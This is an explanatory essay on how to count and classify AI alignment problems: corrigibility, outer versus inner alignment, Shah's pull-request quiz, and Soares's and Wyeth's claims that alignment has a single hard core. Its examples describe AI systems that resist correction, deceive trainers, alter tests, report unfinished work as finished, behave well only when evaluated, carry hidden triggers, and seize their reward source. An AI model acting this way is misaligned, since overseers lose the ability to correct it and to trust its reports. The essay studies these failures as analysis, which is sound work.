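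*The Core of the Alignment Problem is*, a 2022 post from a training programme for alignment researchers, presents corrigibility as a way to gain time to solve alignment more thoroughly. Developers would build a deferential system that doesn't seek power or prevent people from turning it off. According to the post, this plan assumes that corrigibility is an easier or safer target than working out what humanity as a whole would ultimately want. It also assumes that corrigibility is a more "natural" concept than human values, which would presumably make it easier for a system to learn.

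Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, is one fix for the danger of being stuck with a wrong goal, but the wrong goals themselves may still need many fixes. Someone has to notice that a goal is wrong and then find a change in training that corrects it, and that change may well differ from one cause to another. If a chatbot gives bad advice on warfarin and nobody can tell, its willingness to accept correction doesn't help the patient.

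A more serious objection is that developers would have to train corrigibility into a system with the same methods that gave it the wrong goal, so whatever corrupted the goal may have corrupted the corrigibility too. If raters reward what looks good to them, they may reward a system for seeming to welcome correction. If a system has met only small corrections in training, it may have learned to accept only small ones.

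A related proposal in the comments under the post runs into this difficulty. One reader suggests training a system to keep its effects on the world within small limits. Someone replies that developers would first have to define those limits precisely, then make the system adopt them in a way that holds up outside its training. They say these two tasks roughly correspond to the outer and inner alignment problems, which the proposal was supposed to avoid. They add that almost any agent has reasons to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

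That last point strengthens the objection by adding a second way for corrigibility to fail. Even if training successfully instilled corrigibility at first, a system with a wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, since it would stop pursuing that goal once corrected.

Suppose training gives 10 in every 100 systems a wrong goal and leaves 10 in every 100 unwilling to accept correction. If the two faults are unrelated, only about 1 system in 100 has both, and developers can retrain the other 9 that have wrong goals. If the same flaw in training produces both faults, all 10 systems with wrong goals may also resist correction, in which case corrigibility helps with none of them. In both cases 90 systems in 100 accept correction, so a developer who measured only that rate could not tell which case applied.

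The best reply is that corrigibility doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because people can use partial corrigibility to make a system more corrigible. A system that accepts most corrections will probably accept one that makes it accept more. By contrast, slightly wrong values give a system no reason to want better ones. Corrigibility may also be easier to train and check than values. "Stop" means much the same thing in a hospital as in a warehouse, and a developer can see whether a system stopped without being able to judge its medical decisions.

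This reply works only if developers can notice and correct the remaining faults. If a system ignores one correction in ten at random, they will notice and can try again. But if it always resists the one correction that would change its goal, they learn very little from the other nine, and a system capable enough to recognise a test could accept all ten during testing and resist only when it mattered. The reply therefore supports making a system corrigible while it is still too weak to resist, and checking again each time it becomes more capable. It doesn't show that the system will stay corrigible as its capabilities grow.

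Experiments on current models offer limited encouragement. In Anthropic's reruns of its security incidents, a firm note from the operator always stopped Opus 4.7, so its mistake about permission had not made it less willing to obey. Mythos 5 was less reliable, since it sometimes looked for another target after learning that the first was live. The objection, however, is about systems with goals of their own that correction would defeat. Neither model had an evident goal of that kind, and both misjudged their situation while pursuing a task someone had given them.

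Developers can also put part of the correction outside the system, such as a switch that cuts power to the server. A flaw in training can't corrupt the switch directly, but it can produce a system that copies itself to another server or persuades the person at the switch that nothing is wrong. An outside control is independent of the system's goals only while the system can't do either. Unlike corrigibility, an outside control also can't help developers retrain a system that only pretends to have changed.

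## How can one list of difficulties give three different counts?

The following example is entirely invented, because people may disagree about the facts of a real list, which would make it harder to see how the three ways of counting differ.

Suppose a company's AI systems flatter users (A), report unfinished work as finished (B), alter tests so that faulty code passes (C), and behave well only when they detect an evaluation (D). All four difficulties have a single cause, p, which is that training rewards whatever evaluators approve of. Suppose also that nobody can remove p, because the company has no other way to convey what it wants.

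The example is partly realistic. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger's review of a book on superintelligence, attributes the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o directly to training on human approval. The claim that p also causes the other three difficulties is only an assumption of the example.

The company has three possible fixes. Fix f is to use evaluators who check claims before approving them. They count the syllables in the haiku and open the file reported as finished, so flattery and false reports stop earning approval. Fix g is to add automatic checks that the systems can't tamper with, which catch unfinished work and make altering tests pointless. Fix h is to make tests indistinguishable from real use, so that a system can't behave well only when tested.

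| Difficulty | Cause | Signature | Fixes that remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flattery | p | Misleading statement | f |
| B: false reports of finished work | p | Misleading statement | f or g |
| C: altered tests | p | Score that misrepresents conduct | g |
| D: good behaviour only under evaluation | p | Score that misrepresents conduct | h |

The list counts as one problem if we group the difficulties by cause, two if we group them by signature, and three if we group them by fix. Grouping by fix gives three because only f stops the flattery, only g stops the altering of tests, and only h deals with D.

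The strict form of the shared-solution criterion gives another total, four. Even A and B count as separate problems, because fix g removes the false reports but leaves the flattery. The total of three comes from the loose form, where the count is the smallest number of fixes needed to deal with everything.

### A list with many causes and one fix

The totals can also come out in the reverse order. Suppose another company has three systems that have each learned a wrong goal. The first learned it from biased feedback (E), the second from data that covered too few situations (F), and the third from data that someone had tampered with (G). The third system pursues its wrong goal only when a certain phrase appears in its instructions. The operators can stop and retrain all three systems.

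This list counts as three problems when the difficulties are grouped by cause, two when they are grouped by signature, and one when they are grouped by fix. Grouping by signature gives two because E and F show up in ordinary use, while G appears only when its trigger is present.

In practice, that single fix might not be enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe a result showing that hidden triggers like the one in G can remain after training on human feedback, further training on good answers and training on deliberately difficult cases, even when all three are used together. If the operators' retraining had the same weakness, they would need another fix for G, and the count by fix would rise to two.

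### The rule for each count

Counting by signature means sorting each difficulty into one class and then counting the classes as problems. This works only if no difficulty belongs in two classes. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, make the same point about causes of death in animals. A death by predation needs both a predator and an animal that is vulnerable to it, so it belongs in both of the classes biologists have tried to separate, deaths that come from outside the animal and deaths that come from within. Causes and fixes often overlap in this way, so counting them takes different rules.

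Counting by fixes means finding the smallest collection of fixes that together remove every difficulty, which is known as the set cover problem. In the first company's case, f removes {A, B}, g removes {B, C} and h removes {D}. No two of these sets together contain all four difficulties, so the count is three.

To count causes, we list the set of factors that each difficulty needs, then find the smallest hitting set. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016) defines a hitting set as one that shares at least one member with every set on the list. One member is enough because, as *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) explains, when a mechanism needs several conditions together, eliminating any one of them stops it. Wensink and colleagues give the example of the lights in a house, which need bulbs, wiring, switches that are on, a power grid and a power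 source, and go out if any one of these is removed.

Suppose, unlike in the first example, that difficulty X needs both p and hurried evaluators (q), while difficulty Y needs both q and test files that the system can edit (r). The sets are then {p, q} and {q, r}. Removing q alone ends both difficulties, so they count as one problem by cause. Removing p and r also ends both, and both removals are needed because the first ends only X and the second ends only Y. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona call a hitting set minimal if it has no unnecessary member, so {q} and {p, r} are both minimal despite their different sizes. The count has to use the smallest set, or the same two difficulties could count as either one problem or two.

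Counting by cause, like the intervention test, does not require that anyone be able to remove the factor, so the first company's list counts as one problem even though p cannot be removed. If only removable causes counted, that list would have no total.

A difficulty can also arise by more than one route, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. Each route then depends on its own set of factors, and ending the difficulty requires blocking every route. If two routes shared no factors, a single difficulty would count as two problems when counted by cause.

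Set cover and hitting set are mathematically the same task. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona give the example of choosing antibiotics for a patient who may have any of several bacterial strains. A doctor can list the strains that each drug kills and look for the fewest drugs that cover every strain, or list the drugs that kill each strain and look for the smallest set with a drug from every list. Both methods give the same answer. Four difficulties are easy to check by hand, but one search of this kind involved 45,334 drugs and 60 lines of cancer cells. For lists that long, finding the smallest set can be as hard as exam timetabling, so researchers often settle for a small set that may not be the smallest.

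Both rules take the table of causes and fixes as given. People who don't know the causes may be tempted to work backwards and accept the smallest set that could explain everything. *Delayed diagnosis of pulmonary angiosarcoma in a patient presenting with recurrent hemoptysis*, a 2026 case report, describes two opposing principles that doctors use in this situation. Occam's razor favours the fewest diagnoses that explain all the findings, while under Hickam's dictum a patient may have several diseases even when one would explain everything. In the reported case, a single rare tumour did account for all the findings. But it is much easier to show that rewards for approval *could* produce four difficulties than to show that they do.

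### Why sharing a fix does not make groups

If A is the same problem as B, and B is the same problem as C, then A is the same problem as C. Sharing a fix isn't transitive in this way. Flattery shares fix f with false reports, and false reports share fix g with altered tests, but no fix on the list removes both flattery and altered tests. So "shares a fix with" can't mean "is the same problem as".

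Resemblance has the same property. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, observes that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The similarity doesn't carry over from Jamaica to Russia because its basis changes from geography to politics, just as the fix changes from f to g. A count by signature can go wrong in the same way if people group failures that look roughly alike without first deciding which features have to match.

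Set cover gives a number of fixes without dividing the difficulties into that many groups. The first company needs three fixes, but the rule doesn't determine whether false reports belong with flattery or with altered tests. If the company gives each fix to a different team, someone will have to decide which team is responsible for the false reports.

The rule also assumes that fixes keep working when a developer combines them. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, in what they call a highly exploratory analysis. Two of the techniques are representation engineering, which alters the internal patterns a model uses for concepts such as honesty, and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In their table, no condition makes both fail, so set cover gives a count of two.

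That answer is too optimistic. One of the seven conditions is that developers are unwilling to sacrifice much for safety, for instance by accepting a less capable system. Representation engineering requires little sacrifice and can still work under this condition, but Scientist AI requires too much. Using both requires at least as much sacrifice as using Scientist AI alone, so adding representation engineering doesn't solve this problem. It is also unclear whether Scientist AI can be combined with current training methods. Dung and Mai see more promise in pairing representation engineering with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The one condition this pair doesn't cover is that systems generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

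### What the count does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives each problem an 80% chance of being solved, treats the problems as independent, and assumes that all of them need solving. The chance of overall success is then 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each problem:

- one problem: 80%
- two problems: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- three problems: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

These are the forecasts for the first company's list when its difficulties are counted by cause, by signature and by fix. The company's prospects can't depend on how the forecaster counts, so at least two of the three forecasts must be wrong.

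The mistake is to give every kind of item the same 80%. The example stipulates that nobody can remove p, so the chance of removing it is zero. No single task would count as solving a signature. Only the count by fix lists things the company has to do, so only its 51% could be a sensible forecast.

Even that figure is right only if the fixes succeed or fail independently. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, with each of the three fixes failing in 20 of them. If all three fail in the same 20, the company succeeds in the other 80. If no two fail together, the failures cover 60 futures and the company succeeds in only 40. So when a company has three problems and an 80% chance of solving each, its chance of solving all of them can be anywhere from 40% to 80%. For two problems the range is 60% to 80%, so a company with three problems may have better prospects than a company with two.

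A forecaster therefore needs to know how the solutions depend on each other:

P(f, g and h all succeed) = P(f) × P(g, given f) × P(h, given f and g).

If the same skilled staff work on all three fixes, success with f suggests they are good at this, so the chance of success with each later fix should be higher than 80%. If it is 95% for each, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 72%. If the fixes compete for one budget, success with f may have used up the money for g, so the later chances should be lower than 80%.

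A tendency to succeed or fail together makes overall success more likely when every task has to succeed, but less likely when any one safeguard would be enough, as when corrigibility is meant to make up for a wrong goal. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincide.

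The same multiplication can make a disaster look unlikely. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog divided the argument that misaligned AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity into five stages and multiplied their probabilities to get 2.6%. The blogger noted that even five stages at 80% each give only about a one in three chance. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objects that people who reason this way tend to make three errors, a list it takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough when assuming the earlier ones have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they give every stage a middling probability, so that adding stages can drive any total towards zero.

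Bentham's Bulldog replies that each figure already assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. That is the right way to set up the calculation, but the figures still have to reflect the assumption. The blogger gives a 70% chance that better alignment methods will work if ordinary training has not. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, which should lower the chance for the other methods too. Someone who divides alignment into many problems and multiplies the chances of solving each can make the same error in the pessimistic direction, by forgetting that if the first few problems prove solvable, the rest are probably easier.

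Forecasters can't make the problems independent by listing them differently. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* makes this point about research, where dividing a problem saves work only if people can solve the parts more or less separately. Suppose there are ten possible designs for fix f and ten for fix g. If researchers can test each design alone, they have 20 to try. If every design for f works only with particular designs for g, they may have to try 100 pairs. Which case applies depends on how the fixes interact, and a list that names f and g as two items doesn't show that.

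## Why do researchers sort the same failure into different categories?

The best-known attempt to divide alignment into separate parts splits it into two, outer alignment and inner alignment. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to describe a situation where both the training process and the trained system perform a search. Training searches through possible settings of a system's internal numbers for settings that score well. The resulting system may also search, by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that best serves some goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap isn't one, because its designer searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, while the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

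A mesa-optimizer's goal can differ from the objective its programmers trained it on. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent whose goal is to reach red things will score as well as one whose goal is to reach doors. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent that seeks red things may reliably head for the furniture.

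Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the goal the system learns to that objective. In the maze, the programmers wanted the agent to reach doors and rewarded exactly that, so only inner alignment failed.

When Hubinger and colleagues introduced inner alignment, they thought developers might not need to solve it, because they might be able to prevent mesa-optimizers altogether. The split between outer and inner alignment still looked clean. If the training objective matches the intention, and the learned goal matches the training objective, then the learned goal matches the intention. Different researchers could work on the two gaps, because the first lies between people and the machine and the second lies inside the machine. The boat that circled for points was a simple example of the first gap, and the agent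 that ran past the coin was a simple example of the second.

### A quiz about pull requests

Rohin Shah, who led the work on the agent that followed a bad expert, quizzed more than ten full-time alignment researchers on whether each of two failures was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous.

In the first scenario, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. People describe what they want in ordinary language, and human programmers check whether each pull request is useful. If it is, they merge it into the program and the AI gets a reward. The programmers always judge correctly during training. After release, the AI builds human farms, where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

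The second scenario has the same training and the same correct judgements, but the AI has noticed that it is in training. It writes useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the first failure outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. Shah points out that the second scenario is just the first with more information. Anyone who thinks the second is clearly inner should therefore call the first inner or ambiguous.

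The two answers are not strictly contradictory, because people can reasonably change a diagnosis when they learn something new. But the first scenario doesn't rule out deception, so a researcher who thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI was deceiving its trainers, and who would call that inner, can be at most 60% confident that the first failure is outer. One reader of the quiz said they had reasoned much like this and found the first scenario ambiguous but much more likely to be outer. Shah doubts that this explains most of the answers, because most researchers would probably consider deception fairly likely in an AI that goes on to build human farms.

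Shah suspects that people sort a failure by how it is described, calling it outer if the description covers only the training and inner if it includes what the AI was thinking. This can't be a good way to sort failures, since most involve both a training process that produced a bad system and a system whose reasoning led to harm. Shah is less sure that researchers stay confused when they have time to think, because those who took the quiz changed their minds quickly once they discussed it.

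### Sorting by objectives

Shah examined three ways to make the categories precise. One is to compare objectives. A failure is outer if the designers built in an objective that differs from what they want, and inner if the system's behaviour serves a different objective from the one they built in.

To apply this to the quiz, we need to know which objective the designers built in. It could be a programmer's judgement of how well a pull request does its job. No programmer would think well of useless print statements, so the AI has departed from that objective and both failures are inner. The objective could also be whether a programmer merges the pull request. The people on the farms merge these pull requests all day, so the AI is getting exactly what the designers rewarded and both failures are outer. The two objectives gave the same rewards throughout training, so the training record can't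 show which one the designers used.

We can distinguish the boat from the coin agent just by checking whether each received a reward during its failure. In the farm case, someone first has to decide whether a forced merge would earn a reward.

Another researcher raised a further objection, which Shah accepted. Even if the designers knew what reward they would have given on the farm, they never gave it during training, so it can't have influenced what the AI learned.

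### Sorting by generalization

Another approach looks only at the feedback the system actually received. If some of that feedback was bad, the failure is outer. If the feedback was good but the system behaved badly in new situations, the failure is inner.

Whether a failure is inner or outer depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and not rewarding bad ones, both failures are inner, because the programmers approved only useful pull requests. If it means rewarding good outputs only when the system produced them for good reasons, the second failure becomes outer, because the programmers rewarded pull requests that the AI wrote to deceive them. The first becomes ambiguous, because we don't know the AI's reasons.

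| How we sort | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By objectives, if the objective is a programmer's judgement | Inner | Inner |
| By objectives, if the objective is getting merged | Outer | Outer |
| By generalization, if good feedback rewards good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| By generalization, if good feedback also requires good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

None of these definitions makes the first failure outer and the second inner, as the researchers' majority answers did.

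Shah sees two advantages in sorting by generalization. First, researchers don't have to work out what reward the designers would have given in situations that never came up in training, though they may still have to ask what reward they would have given for actions the system didn't take, such as leaving out a requested feature because it created a security flaw. Second, the categories are more closely connected to fixes. Developers can improve bad feedback, and they can address bad generalization by training the system on more varied situations. Sorting by objectives can point to a useless fix, because correcting feedback only for situations that never arise in training doesn't change the system that training produces.

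One commenter defended the distinction between outer and inner failures for training that scores only what a system does. On this view both failures are inner, because the AI was never rewarded for behaviour that went against the programmers' intention. The commenter also thought that such training is almost certainly a terrible plan, and that the distinction loses its meaning once training also takes account of a system's thoughts.

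Shah replied that the distinction could still hold in that case if good feedback is defined as feedback that encourages doing the right thing for the right reasons. Shah's main objection was that most real failures are a mixture. If the programmers had wrongly approved three pull requests out of 10,000, we could not tell from the definition whether that was enough bad feedback to make the farms an outer failure.

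### Sorting by root cause

When a failure has several causes, it is natural to ask which was the main one. Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, suggests calling a failure outer if its primary cause was incorrect rewards, and inner if it was the system's inductive biases. Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead a learning system to settle on one of the many patterns that fit its training.

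Shah considers this an improvement for informal thinking but hard to make precise, because failures often have no single root cause. Even the quiz has no agreed answer. Every reward in it was correct, so the inductive biases look responsible. But the reader who thought the first failure was probably outer was also thinking of root causes. Shah attributed this to the reader counting the choice of training situations as part of the outer problem.

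*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report that Shah led, retells the pull-request story with reviewers who miss subtle faults. It gives two reasons for the AI's behaviour. The developers rewarded it for getting code deployed even when the code had problems, and it developed a long-term goal of getting code deployed. The report gives similar pairs of reasons for flattery and several other failures, but warns that there may be no clear line between the two kinds of reason.

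A failure can also require both kinds of cause. The DeepMind report's greatest concern is a system that knowingly pursues a long-term goal its developers don't want and disempowers people to achieve it. According to the report, this requires flawed rewards, a learned goal that generalizes badly, and greater capability. If that is right, correcting either the rewards or the generalization would prevent the failure, so both pass the intervention test for a cause. Calling the failure only outer or only inner would leave out one of the ways to prevent it.

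Ngo's proposal classifies some mixtures by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. A failure is clearly outer if correcting a few examples would have prevented it, and clearly inner if the system's biases were so strong that changing the rewards would have been a very hard way to prevent it. Most failures would lie between the two.

How a failure is classified also depends on what developers can reward. At present they mostly reward behaviour, but some researchers have proposed rewarding a system's internal activity too. If that worked, developers could penalise the deception in Shah's second scenario during training, and the failure would be classified as outer instead of inner. Ngo welcomes this because it would turn an obscure failure into one that people can see how to fix. But it also means that a scheme meant to classify failures by their causes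 partly classifies them by which fixes are available.

Root cause is only one of the framings that Ngo recommends switching between. The simplest is based on behaviour, and depends on whether a competent but undesirable act would earn a high or low reward from the original reward function. Ngo says this becomes unclear when the new situation is very different from training, as the farm is. Another is based on the goals represented inside the system, and depends on whether different rewards could have prevented the bad ones. The most speculative applies to systems that keep learning after release, and classifies a failure as outer if better feedback could quickly have changed the system's goals. Ngo sees no need to decide whether "quickly" means 10 rounds of adjustment or 100,000. That is reasonable for studying how failures arise, but anyone who wants to count them has to choose a cutoff.

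### Contraception and the definition of inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy for training. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, but people have other goals, and some decide not to have children. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth (2020) uses the same analogy to argue that researchers were putting many failures in the wrong category.

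Wentworth's examples are contraception and masturbation. Our distant ancestors had no contraceptive pills, so a willingness to use them did not reduce anyone's number of children. The pills arrived after the "training" was over, so Wentworth considers this an outer failure, because success in the ancestral environment was a poor guide to success in the modern one. Masturbation, however, was always possible. Wentworth presumes that it wasted a little effort and that evolution never removed it, which makes it a true inner failure.

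The general argument starts with a trained system that behaves badly after release. If no other system could have done better by the standard of its training, the training rewarded a bad system as highly as any other, which is an outer failure. Otherwise, the search stopped before finding the best system, so inner failures can come only from imperfect searching. By this reasoning, an agent that ran past the coin would count as an outer failure if it had done perfectly in training, although other researchers use that agent as the standard example of an inner failure.

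Ngo objected that under this definition almost any problem that first appears after release counts as an outer alignment problem. Training can never include every situation, and most of the dangers people worry about involve systems gaining abilities they did not have in training. Hubinger objected that outer alignment concerns only the objective, not the situations in which a system trains. Shah preferred to define inner alignment by how a system behaves after release, whether or not it contains a mesa-optimizer.

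Wentworth eventually concluded that the disagreement came largely from different definitions, and restated the argument in the others' terms: a good objective, good generalization and a complete search are together enough for alignment. The restated argument has three conditions where the original had two, because the others had treated failures to generalize as inner problems while Wentworth had treated them as outer ones. Hubinger acknowledged in the same discussion that the original definitions were precise but covered only systems that are optimizers, and that people, including Hubinger, had begun using the terms more widely.

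### Does the split make alignment harder?

The distinction between outer and inner alignment can also describe a plan to find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that pursues it. Turner (2022) argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that this is a bad plan because each step may be harder than alignment itself.

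Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. Under the plan, they find a way to grade its proposals, perhaps by how many diamonds an expert expects each one to produce, and train the AI to care about the grade. Turner objects that this AI cares about the expert's estimate, not about diamonds, and will fool the expert if that raises the estimate. The grading must therefore withstand a very capable system looking for mistakes in it, and nobody has found a grading method that good, even for a task as small as putting a strawberry on a plate. The plan also requires an AI that cares only about the grade, which Turner says nobody has ever observed.

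In Turner's view, rewards are tools for shaping a system and don't have to describe the finished result. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may reward it for lifting its front paws.

Human values are Turner's other main evidence. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends is not maximising the activity of the brain's reward system, yet past rewards helped to form the loyalty behind the act. If alignment is split into outer and inner problems, human values count as an inner alignment failure, and a developer who insists on solving inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced them. Turner guesses that this argument should roughly double the odds against the outer and inner approach. That modest weight seems about right, since the same process also produces cruel people.

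Turner also accepts that developers can control rewards much better than they can control what a system comes to value. Even if rewards don't have to describe the goal, developers still have to predict which values a given series of rewards will produce, which Turner regards as the main unsolved problem. The argument therefore replaces two problems with one, without showing that the remaining problem is easy.

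The argument does show that counting the steps in a plan is not a way to count the problems in alignment. Someone who plans to drive to work may have to repair the car and find a parking space, but would need to do neither if they took the train. Similarly, solving outer and inner alignment might be sufficient to align a system but not necessary. The two steps may not even need separate solutions. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* points out that being able to understand a neural network's internal workings would help with both.

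Martín Soto proposes dividing alignment by situation instead of by the parts of a solution. Each problem would be how to get a particular kind of good behaviour in a particular setting. One might cover settings where no single decision can do much harm, and another settings where a few decisions could be catastrophic. Feedback, training and generalization stay together within each problem, so researchers don't have to separate things that affect each other. They can also use facts about the setting that a general theory would have to ignore.

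Soto also argues that the label can depend on where people draw the boundary of the system. If someone puts a harmless outer shell around a dangerous AI and calls the whole package "the AI", any alignment failure becomes an inner one, although the danger is the same. Dividing failures by setting avoids this difficulty but leaves open how many settings there are. A hospital could be one setting, or its pharmacy and operating theatre could be two.

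### Keeping the terms for plans

Shah concludes that people should stop sorting every failure into outer or inner. The boat and the coin agent fit the categories well, but many failures don't. The distinction is more useful for organising a plan, and Shah suggests one with three steps. Developers decide what good feedback would be, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the system would act badly so they can correct the problem. The second step roughly corresponds to outer alignment and the third to inner alignment.

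The line between outer and inner alignment depends on how good feedback is defined. If good feedback must reward an AI only when it acts for good reasons, then examining the AI's thoughts for deception is part of building the feedback process, although most researchers would call it inner alignment work. Shah would therefore avoid both terms, even in plans, and talk about the quality of the feedback, the range of training situations, and what the system knows that its overseers don't.

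Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, still uses the terms to name two reasons alignment might be hard. Outer alignment is now the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment is the problem of making sure models don't generalize in misaligned ways. Hubinger thinks developers have not really met the first problem yet and have met only an easy version of the second. Shah's quiz isn't a problem for this usage, because a warning about future systems doesn't require anyone to classify a particular failure.

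Shah's proposal has a drawback for people who investigate failures. Suppose a company has recorded 50 incidents. If it could label 40 of them outer and 10 inner, it would have a simple reason to spend more on feedback than on varied training. Without the labels, it can still check whether anyone rewarded similar behaviour in training, whether training covered similar situations, and whether the system knew something its overseers didn't. The answers are more useful for choosing a repair, but one incident can reveal all three kinds of fault, so the number of faults may not add up to 50.

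Comparisons between companies also become harder. If one company's plan defines good feedback by the AI's outputs alone and another's also considers the AI's reasons, the first company will classify a deceptive AI as a failure to generalize and the second will classify it as a failure of feedback. They could report different numbers of feedback failures even if they agreed on everything the AI did and thought.

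## What does it mean to say that alignment has a single hard core?

The terms outer and inner alignment divide the subject in two, but some researchers think a single obstacle matters more than either half. They say that every serious plan for aligning a very capable system will run into it, and that most of the field is working on something else. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a well-known version of this claim in 2022. Cole Wyeth, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, made a stronger one in May 2026.

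### Capabilities that outrun alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that at some point an AI system will start to do well in situations far from those it trained on. It could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the moon even though evolution never selected for rocket engineers. Soares calls this change a sharp left turn and expects the system's alignment to fail at the same time.

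Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains a system in video games and simulations to pursue whatever goal its operators describe in English. The system lets certain characters remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the system still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to do, but it no longer accepts removal and starts to deceive its operators when this helps it avoid shutdown.

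The two lessons differ because accurate reasoning is useful for almost any goal, so many kinds of training teach it. Nothing comparable pushes a system towards the goal its developers intended. A system whose goal is to obtain diamonds needs correct arithmetic as much as one whose goal is to obtain strawberries, so learning arithmetic doesn't steer a system towards either goal. Both systems also have a reason to avoid shutdown, which works against whatever their developers taught them about it.

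Soares combines two ways of counting problems. The first is by shared cause. Soares places this problem "slightly upstream" of two others, directing a system at a chosen goal and keeping it corrigible. Both appear in the strawberry problem, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Making the strawberries and not something else shows that people can direct the system, and stopping afterwards suggests that it is corrigible. The second way is by what plans must address. Soares claims that every viable plan will probably have to deal with this problem.

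In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares calls solving this problem "necessary but not sufficient" and endorses work on others, so he doesn't claim that they share a solution. He also calls it only "one of the most central" technical challenges, so his view allows for several.

The prediction is hard to test in advance. Its main evidence is the single case of human evolution, and Soares expects that people have already seen most of the warning signs. Watching systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn could change Soares's mind, but Soares doesn't say which levels.

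### Learners that interfere with their own correction

Wyeth wrote the post *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, where "RL" means reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Wyeth claims that one thing makes alignment hard for every approach, rather than "a bunch of unrelated things" each making one approach hard. The argument has five steps.

1. Nobody can write down in code what it means for a machine to serve a particular person. If developers define that person as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the machine could seize the terminal and become its own master.
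2. The machine therefore has to learn what serving that person means. Nobody can write down what a cat looks like either, and developers easily train cat detectors. But such learning is fragile, and a detector that learned from indoor phone photos will probably do badly on a drone.
3. A person's preferences are harder to learn than cats, because people want different things in different circumstances. The machine also has to learn how to act, which usually means trying things and seeing what happens. So it must be fairly competent before it can learn what the person wants, and perhaps before it can learn to care.
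4. Developers usually deal with fragile learning by trial and error. They release a system, see what goes wrong, repair the training and try again. This works while people are more capable than the system and can clean up after it.
5. A sufficiently competent system can interfere with the repairs, and if it has not yet learned to care what people want, it may have a reason to. For example, a system that pursues reward could get more of it by taking control of whatever provides it.

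A restaurant owner who lets a new chef open the post could have a small version of this problem. The owner can't define good food precisely and expects to correct the chef as complaints arrive by post. If the chef earns a bonus for every week without a complaint, the owner may never see one, and so may never learn that the soup is bad. Similarly, the interference in Wyeth's argument makes permanent the faults that developers could otherwise have repaired, though it doesn't cause those faults.

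Step 3 depends on the order in which a system learns things, and current training complicates that step. Developers first train a language model on human writing, and only later train it to act. According to the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the first stage produces a model that "understands human values fairly innately". Wyeth can reply that a system can understand what people want without caring about it, as a good fraudster does. But the argument then depends on competence coming before caring, and Wyeth says only that this may happen.

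Garriga-Alonso also rejects the pessimism of steps 4 and 5, arguing that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to take over. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also argues that developers can improve their safeguards as their models improve. But he told Transformer that alignment was still "on easy mode" because the models of early 2026 were not really superhuman. Wyeth, too, expects trial and error to work on systems weaker than their developers, so its success so far doesn't favour either side much.

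In July 2026 Wyeth helped launch AIXI Labs, a safety organisation named after AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Its announcement restates the central question as how to teach an agent to act competently for people without corrupting the teaching. One reader objected that AIXI treats reward as something to maximise, whereas developers use it to signal what they want. The reader argues that developers have settled on pretraining followed by short tasks with a fairly secure source of reward because this conveys what they want reasonably well. If that is right, a proof that AIXI would interfere with its teachers might not apply to the systems companies build.

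### A shared obstacle is a fourth way to count

The first three ways of counting sort difficulties by their causes, their solutions or the kind of failure they produce. Wyeth instead sorts plans by the obstacle that stops them. This gives "one problem" a separate meaning, an obstacle that proposed solutions share, which concerns how proposals fail rather than how systems fail.

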